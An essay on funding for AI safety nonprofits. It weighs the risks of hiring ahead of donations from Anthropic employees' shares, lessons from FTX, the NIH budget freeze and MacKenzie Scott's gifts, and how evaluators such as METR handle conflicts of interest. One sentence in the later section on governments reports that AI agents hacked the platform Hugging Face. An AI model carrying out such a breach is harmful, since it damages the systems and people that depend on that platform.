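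The Anthropic money is spread across many more potential donors than FTX's fortune, which belonged mainly to one man. Anthropic has seven co-founders and about 5,300 employees. Cameron Meyer Shorb of the Wild Animal Initiative, who expected midsize donors to play an outsize role, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. A nonprofit with ten donors who each give $100,000 is safer than one with a single donor who gives $1 million, because all ten are unlikely to lose interest at once. But if all ten still hold Anthropic shares, a crash in the share price would hurt them all at the same time.

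Anthropic's shares also trade on a public exchange, so nonprofits can see a fall in their price as it happens, and donors can sell once their lock-up ends. Much of FTX's wealth was in tokens that nobody could have sold in large amounts without driving down the price, and outsiders didn't know that customers' money was missing.

The risk of a clawback is much lower too. FTX owed its customers billions when it failed, but a fall in Anthropic's share price would give nobody a claim on shares that employees had earned and donated. Some risk would remain if a donor went bankrupt soon after giving, or if Anthropic made cash gifts while unable to pay its debts. Anthropic's matching donations are in its own shares, so they take no cash from creditors and would probably be a poor target for a claim.

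A nonprofit that has received cash from an Anthropic employee can hire with more confidence than a Future Fund grantee could in 2022. If it has only heard that the employee plans to give, it runs about the same risk as Korbinian Kettnaker, who started a PhD before his grant had arrived.

### What happened when medical research money stopped growing

The US government nearly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1998 and 2003. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and stopped by 2006. *Be Careful What You Wish For* reports that spending, adjusted for research costs, rose 66% and then fell 10.9%, which left it almost 50% higher than before the doubling. The paper overstates this fall when it describes it as largely undoing the increase.

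Scientists' chances of getting a grant fell by more than a quarter within three years, according to figures in Freeman and Van Reenen.

| Type of application | Success rate in 2003 | Success rate in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| From scientists without a previous NIH grant | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| From previously funded scientists | 35.1% | 23.6% |
| To continue an existing grant | 49.4% | 35.0% |

The boom had created more researchers who needed grants. Between 2003 and 2006, applications from scientists new to NIH funding rose 12% while their awards fell 20%. Scientists also applied more often because their odds were worse, which gave reviewers more to read. A slump in AI safety funding could also lead to more applications, leaving nonprofits waiting longer for decisions just as their reserves ran down.

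Young researchers suffered much of the harm. Labs had hired many postdocs during the boom, and when growth stopped, those postdocs were competing for no more independent posts than before, and perhaps fewer. Labs came under pressure to cut staff, and the NIH reduced the number of lead scientists in its own labs by 9%. But young scientists' share of grants had been shrinking since well before the doubling, so the boom and freeze explain only part of their trouble.

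Openings can fall sharply even if nobody loses a job. Freeman and Van Reenen describe the research workforce with a simple formula:

researchers this year = new entrants + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, loses 10% of them each year, and grows by 20 a year until it has 200. In the last year of growth, it has to hire 38 people, 20 to expand and 18 to replace those who left. The next year it needs only 20, all of them replacements. Someone who chose to train when the field was hiring 38 people a year will find about half as many openings, although the field has not shrunk.

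Freeman and Van Reenen also assume that fast growth costs disproportionately more than slow growth, because building five labs at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If the cost rises with the square of the number of hires, adding 20 people in one year costs 20², or 400 units, while adding four a year for five years costs 5 × 4², or 80. This favors hiring a few people early. A nonprofit that expects to need 20 more people could begin with four instead of hiring all 20 when the money arrives.

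The NIH case can't show whether hiring before a funding increase is worthwhile, because the labs grew as the money came in. Doctoral training takes longer than an AI safety fellowship, and many AI safety researchers could move to a company if grants ran out. But the episode shows that a freeze after rapid growth can hurt newcomers badly even when total funding stays far above its old level. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a little to each grant for a stabilization fund, which would support researchers when spending levels off. An AI safety funder could do the same for its grantees.

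### What nonprofits did with MacKenzie Scott's gifts

MacKenzie Scott gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in five years, with no restrictions on how or when they could spend it. Many of the gifts came as a surprise. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of the recipients, 813 of whom (43%) responded. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

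About two thirds of the organizations had used the money to add staff. In a smaller survey two years earlier, covered by Fortune (2022), 73% were hiring staff or consultants. But they hired cautiously, adding a median of two posts at organizations with a median of 50 staff. At $100,000 each, two posts would use only 4% of a $5 million gift per year.

Of the organizations that had added staff, 72% had kept the new posts and another 25% had kept them and expanded further. Ten nonprofits, or 2%, had not kept posts they had meant to be permanent.

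Only 15% of recipients had spent the whole gift, though, and those that received one in 2020 had typically spent 60% of it. About a quarter expected some or a lot of difficulty in paying the continuing costs of what the gift had started. The 2% figure is therefore better evidence of how nonprofits manage while they still have money left than of what happens afterward.

Reserves are probably part of the reason so few posts disappeared. Two years after a gift, recipients typically had enough cash to cover twice as many months of spending as similar nonprofits did. One leader decided against hiring people "in a way that would be unsustainable". The leader's organization instead paid off debt and built an endowment, which freed some of its ordinary budget for better pay and free health insurance.

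The survey's results may be too optimistic. Scott's team had chosen organizations with stable finances and experienced leaders, and organizations that had closed were unlikely to respond. The center had also received $10 million from Scott, although it paid for the study with other donors' money. More important for AI safety nonprofits, Scott's recipients had the cash before they hired, so their experience supports careful hiring after a large gift but not hiring in the hope of one.

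Benefits Data Trust, a Philadelphia nonprofit that helped people claim government benefits, shows that an employer can close despite a large gift. It received $20 million from Scott in 2022, when it had 340 staff. The gift pushed its revenue that year to $46 million, from $28 million in 2021. By October 2023 it was on course to lose $9.8 million that year, according to a board document obtained by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The newspaper's *Benefits Data Trust is shutting down in 60 days* (2024) reports that the nonprofit announced its closure in June 2024.

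WHYY's *Philly's Benefits Data Trust shutters after 20 years* describes grants that expired without replacements, three rounds of layoffs and a final 273 dismissals. Mike Pearson, who had helped run the call center, said the trust had used part of Scott's gift to raise its lowest-paid workers' wages. He thought this was a good idea but worried about using one-time money to fund lasting pay and benefits. The gift probably didn't cause the closure. The founder said the trust's public contracts had always paid less than the work cost, and Pearson also blamed heavy spending on software of limited use.

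### How a director can prepare

A director can do a lot to prepare without adding to the payroll. GiveDirectly, the cash-transfer charity, spent months looking for the biggest obstacles to rapid growth before it tried to get more phones for recipients. At many AI safety nonprofits, the biggest obstacle is a lack of experienced managers. Finding a manager can take a year, but the search costs little until someone accepts the job.

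If the 20-person nonprofit hires a research manager at a full cost of $300,000 a year, its runway falls from 12 months to a little over 11, and it can recruit several juniors at once when a grant arrives. If it instead starts with six juniors at $150,000 each, its runway falls to about ten months and it may have nobody to supervise them. Hiring the manager first is cheaper and leaves fewer people at risk if the grant never comes.

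Fixed-term posts suit work that has a clear end or is funded by a fixed-length grant. A nonprofit with 18 months of funding for a project can offer an 18-month contract and extend it if the funder renews. But people with secure jobs may turn it down, and experienced managers usually have the best alternatives. For them, a permanent post with guaranteed severance may work better. Six months' severance on a $240,000 salary is $120,000, which the nonprofit should set aside before it makes the offer.

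The director should also decide in advance at what point to stop hiring, for instance when cash and signed commitments would cover less than 12 months of expenses, including the new staff. Money that a donor has only talked about shouldn't count. Teresa Harrison, an economist at Drexel University, told WHYY that boards should regularly ask executives how the organization would survive a worst case, such as the sudden loss of its largest grant. Harrison thought the two months that Benefits Data Trust allowed itself were too short to close or merge responsibly, so a reserve also needs to cover a longer closure or merger.

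If a nonprofit has a good case for growing sooner than its reserves allow, the director can ask an existing funder to pay for the early hires. Coefficient already believes that money is worth more now than in two years. A funder with billions of dollars can survive a wrong guess about donations from Anthropic's employees much more easily than a nonprofit with 20 staff.

### What an applicant can ask

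An applicant can learn most of what matters from a few direct questions:

- How many months could the organization pay everyone, including the people it plans to hire, from cash and signed grants alone?
- When does the largest grant end, and when will the funder decide whether to renew it?
- Which grant pays for this post, and would the post continue without it?
- Does any of the money in the budget depend on a donor selling shares first?
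- How much notice and severance would staff get if the funding failed?

The answers are most useful together. If an organization has 14 months of runway but its main funder won't decide on a renewal until month 12, a new employee could have only two months' warning. If the decision is due in month six, there are eight months left to find other funding or another job.

Current cash is a better guide than public accounts or forecasts. When Benefits Data Trust closed in 2024, its latest public tax filing, for 2022, showed an $11 million surplus. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that its board heard a forecast of a break-even year six months before voting to close. Former employees said the trust was still bringing in new staff between May and June, according to Route Fifty's *A nonprofit’s abrupt closure puts access to public benefits at risk* (2024). An applicant who knew about the surplus,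 the forecast and the hiring could reasonably have thought the job was safe.

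## Whether nonprofits can take lab wealth and stay independent

Some nonprofits may turn down money from Anthropic's employees even when the money is available. METR and similar groups evaluate AI companies' models and safety claims, and a damaging finding could lower the price of the donors' shares. Other groups want governments to stop the companies from building more powerful systems. A group that depends on donations from people at AI companies may become less willing to criticize those companies, or outsiders may assume that it has.

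The issue became more pressing around the time of Anthropic's listing. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some prominent people in AI safety who once saw the company as an ally now see it as a threat. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI systems to autonomously build more powerful ones. One protester, Jacob Coxon, had quit his research job at Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

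### Who the money comes from

An AI company that funds a nonprofit directly can attach conditions. When Anthropic gave $20 million to the advocacy group Public First Action, many people expected the money to pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic had barred the group from using the donation to influence federal elections. Nonprofits can also receive non-cash help from companies. METR takes no funding from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models.

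An executive who gives to a nonprofit may also decide whether it can test the company's models. Ordinary employees have no such power, but thousands of them own shares in the company and gain when the share price rises. A pooled fund combines gifts from many donors, and its own staff choose the grantees. A nonprofit may not know how much of a grant from such a fund came from AI shares.

Anthropic's matching program makes it harder to separate employee money from company money. Under its original three-for-one terms, three quarters of a matched gift came from the company. A nonprofit that accepts employees' gifts but refuses company money would have to decide whether to decline the match.

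### What nonprofits accept

METR's rules on accepting lab money have become stricter as that money has come closer to being available. In an earlier fundraising post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from AI companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, if these made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it had usually been stricter than that. By December, METR's *Why donate?* ruled out all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" seem to cover gifts through donor-advised funds, which many employees use.

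Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, accepts some money that METR refuses. According to its *Donate* page, Encode does not take money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at frontier AI companies, but it has taken gifts from rank-and-file employees at all of the frontier companies. The Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, refuses contributions from frontier companies and does not currently accept personal gifts from their employees.

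Transformer found in March 2026 that the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from these employees. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* sets detailed rules for consulting, including a 10% cap on the share of its revenue that comes from for-profit AI developers and a right to publish what it learns, but it has no rule on personal gifts from the developers' employees. A group without a published policy may still refuse such gifts privately.

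Transformer's comparison of these policies covered its own publisher, the Tarbell Center. According to its *Editorial standards and ethics*, Transformer is a project of the center and gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving. It disclosed both ties in the article.

Some nonprofits sell their work to AI companies. Epoch AI lists paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Before taking on a partner, it considers whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and it promises to disclose any industry sponsorship. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it gains financially when the industry does well.

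Apollo Research believes evaluators should earn a fair price for their work, as they do in older industries. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges market rates and refuses any fee that depends on the result. It takes no other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates, and it bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules make it harder for a company to buy a good result, but a company that dislikes the result can hire someone else next time. METR avoids this problem by relying on donors, though donors can also stop giving.

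### Bias without anyone applying pressure

A nonprofit is biased if its funding changes what it studies, finds or publishes. Merely looking biased also does harm, because an evaluation is of little use if governments and the public don't believe it.

Refusing lab money doesn't always prevent suspicion. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* covers an attack on Tarbell for taking money from critics of AI. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's director, replied that Tarbell kept a strict firewall between its funding and its fellows' journalism, and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting.

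Donors can influence a field by putting pressure on the groups they fund or by choosing which groups to fund. A group under pressure might soften a report for fear of losing a grant, even if no donor asks it to. *Incoming money integrity and collective action problems*, an EA Forum post, raises the concern that charities competing for Anthropic employees' donations will be tempted to mislead those employees.

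Donors can change a field by choosing which groups to fund, even if every group remains honest. Suppose one nonprofit wants better tests of AI models and another wants a ban on larger ones. AI lab employees give the first $5 million and the second $100,000. Neither changes its views, but the first can hire 16 people at $300,000 each and the second can't hire anyone. After a few years, most people with jobs in the field will favor testing. Rules that protect editorial independence don't prevent this, because they stop donors from pressuring groups but don't affect which groups donors fund.

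### The argument about donors' shares

The fullest version of this worry is *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay from March 2026. "Moloch" is a nickname for a bad outcome that a group produces without anyone choosing it. The essay's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who work at AI companies own shares in them and will soon be major donors to AI safety.
2. Some safety work threatens the value of those shares, especially work that says a company should slow down, stop or submit to outside authority.
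3. Employees will tend to find such work less convincing, because they share an employer, colleagues and a financial interest.
4. They also use the same advisers, so their preferences will add up instead of canceling out.
5. Groups that do this work will therefore receive less of the new money, even if every donor is sincere.

A pause in AI development would almost certainly hurt Anthropic's share price. The effect of other safety work is less clear. Test results can embarrass a company or reassure its customers, and a law that binds every developer could help Anthropic if its rivals found it harder to obey.

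Simple greed is also a poor explanation for the bias. A $10,000 gift to a protest group won't noticeably change the value of a trillion-dollar company, so an employee has almost no financial reason to withhold it. If bias exists, it more likely comes from what employees believe. The essay suggests that people at Anthropic gradually absorb the company's view of safety. A commenter added that the effect begins before employees are hired, because people who think a company should not build advanced AI are unlikely to join one that does.

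The essay concedes that employees disagree and that some may fund groups like PauseAI, but its argument needs only enough agreement to affect the total. It also sets a demanding standard for independence, under which donors have captured a group once its dependence on them weakens its ability to publish findings against their interests, even if it currently has no such findings. By that standard, an honest group that gets most of its money from Anthropic's employees has already lost some independence. This is a sensible standard for an auditor, but it applies to dependence on any donor, including Coefficient.

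### Holly Elmore's accusation

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international pause in AI development. Elmore wrote in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* that Open Philanthropy refused in 2023 to explore a pause as a policy and gave nonsensical reasons. Elmore claimed the real reason was that "they serve Anthropic's interests", but offered no supporting documents or inside account. Elmore's earlier comment in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* said only that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons".

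Someone might suspect this because of Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic, though those ties don't show that Anthropic's interests affected the decision. Holden Karnofsky, who was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the start of 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. Tuna and Moskovitz kept a stake in Anthropic until 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* values the stake at $500 million.

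There are more ordinary explanations. Open Philanthropy had just raised its funding bar, and Good Ventures was wary of some political work. One reader of Elmore's post thought people mostly disagreed about how well a pause movement would work, how the public would receive it and how much safety work was possible inside the companies. Another reader noted that a funder could reject a group for anything from strong opposition to thinking it fell just below the bar.

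Coefficient doesn't appear to have answered Elmore publicly. The nearest thing to a reply is Smith's (2026) interview with Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger said "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and did not think Coefficient had the same personal stakes as others. But he was answering a question about the hostility between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, not about PauseAI.

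Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list close relationships and financial interests at least once a year. Its legal team can recommend that an investigator disclose a conflict, bring in an independent reviewer or step aside. The public summary covers staff but has no rule about shares owned by the donors whose money Coefficient directs. Outsiders could better judge the accusation if Coefficient published its reasons for refusing groups that campaign against AI companies.

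### The case for taking the money

Employees of AI companies know the risks firsthand, and some of them want outsiders to have more power over their employers. Encode describes its donors at these companies as people who "strongly wish to see their own industry regulated". Encode is describing its own donors and gives no amounts, but its account shows that owning AI shares doesn't stop everyone from funding regulation. Anthropic also says that good AI governance means "*more* scrutiny of companies like ours". This is weaker evidence, because a company can choose to support the kinds of scrutiny it finds easiest to accept.

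Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky. But he said he would be "very enthusiastic" if Anthropic's employees spent their money on improving their own industry, because they understand it better than anyone.

Refusing the money also makes it harder to hire. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that a lack of funds partly limited its recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. If METR turned down $3 million a year from these donors, it could fund ten fewer posts at $300,000 each. That is a large reduction for an organization that spent $8.2 million in 2024, and a smaller METR might miss dangers that a larger one would find.

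Governments can't easily fill the gap. Berger told Smith that their AI safety institutes had struggled to keep staff. When AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which relies largely on Coefficient's grants, to help analyze the breach.

Anthropic may need nonprofits as reviewers. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, recommends outside reviews of AI companies' safety claims. Since February 2026, the policy has required reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, acknowledged that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews.

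A reviewer that keeps donated Anthropic shares has a financial interest in the company. Selling the shares at once removes that interest, but the reviewer may still hope for more gifts next year. Refusing, as METR does, therefore seems right for groups that formally judge Anthropic's safety, at least while they can raise enough money elsewhere. The case for refusing is weaker for a group that trains new researchers, because nobody relies on it to judge the company.

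### Which jobs would grow

If donors' ties to AI companies influence their giving, the mix of jobs should change differently than if donors fund whatever they think reduces risk most.

| Kind of post | If ties to AI companies shape giving | If donors fund what they think reduces risk most |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Grows fast, partly because it can improve the companies' products | Grows fast, because employees know this work best |
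| Evaluation | Grows mainly where results feed into companies' voluntary policies | Grows at any good group that accepts the money |
| Governance | Grows for voluntary standards but lags for binding limits | Grows for both |
| Advocacy for a pause | Lags | Grows only if donors think a pause would help and is achievable |

Rapid growth in alignment research and slow growth in pause advocacy would each fit either explanation. Governance jobs would be more informative. If groups that write voluntary standards grew much faster than equally good groups that draft binding laws, that would suggest bias.

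A type of work can also gain jobs while losing influence within the field. Suppose AI safety receives $1.6 billion a year and pause campaigns get 1% of it, enough for about 53 posts at $300,000 each. New donors then add another $1.6 billion but give only 0.5% of it to pause campaigns. The campaigns could then pay for 80 posts, 50% more than before, but they would have less influence because funding for the rest of the field would have slightly more than doubled.

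*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* predicts that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will supply more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding, groups that have recommended binding limits will grow more slowly than average, and METR will grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic. The author would accept being wrong if more than half the money came from outside the industry and nonprofits' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

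METR is now a poor test case because it refuses gifts from lab employees. If it grows slowly, that policy may be the cause. A better test would compare how donors with and without AI shares divide their money among the same groups in the same year. Even then, employees might give less to pause campaigns because they know more about AI rather than because they own shares. Following the same people after they leave a company and sell their shares would help separate these explanations. If many of them began funding groups they had previously ignored, their ties to the company had probably influenced their giving.

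Public grant data can't support such a comparison yet. Donor-advised funds can hide who gave the money, and Epoch AI lists only donations of $70,000 or more. Gifts to METR through the donation site Every.org arrive in batches. Researchers would also need to know which applicants were refused.

### Ways to protect independence

Pooled funds reduce pressure on grantees, who can't easily tell which donor a critical report might offend. But if most of a fund's donors work at AI companies, its staff have reason to keep those donors happy. METR accepts grants from Longview's pooled funds. It has a rule against gifts made "at the direction of" AI company employees, but it isn't entirely clear whether the rule covers employees' money when a fund's staff choose to send it to METR.

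Capping lab donors' share of a nonprofit's budget limits how much it loses if they leave. A group that raises $4.5 million from other sources could accept $500,000 from AI employees under a 10% cap, or nearly $4.5 million under METR's old limit of just under half. At $300,000 a post, the first amount would fund one new post and the second 14. The cap has to count all of a company's employees together, since 20 employees who each give 3% of the budget would supply 60% of it.

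The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that technology companies helped found, takes a different precaution. Its *Transparency and Governance* says that the Partnership treats its primary corporate funding as general support, with no specific project attached, to limit companies' influence on its agenda. This stops a company from paying only for projects it likes, but the company can still stop giving. Paying a multi-year grant in full at the start would give more protection, because the company couldn't respond to a critical report in the first year by withholding money for salaries in the second.

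Disclosure lets readers judge a group's work with its funding in mind. It is harder to get from political groups because they can use a legal form that keeps some donors' names private. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* argues against this secrecy. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who had given $500,000 to a political committee, told Transformer that the practice "seems pretty standard". But disclosure doesn't replace a departing donor's money or help a group that lab donors never wanted to fund.

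A nonprofit that wants to stay independent of AI companies needs donors without ties to them. The technology site TNW warned in September 2026 that independent scrutiny of advanced AI was coming to depend on the value of the companies being scrutinized. A well-known group can find other money, as METR has. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office.

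Less popular groups will find this harder, but some need little money. PauseAI US already had support from SFF and the Future of Life Institute. It had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000, and hoped to raise $1 million in 2026, partly to hire. One foundation with no stake in AI could fund that expansion with a grant smaller than many that Coefficient makes to a single research group.
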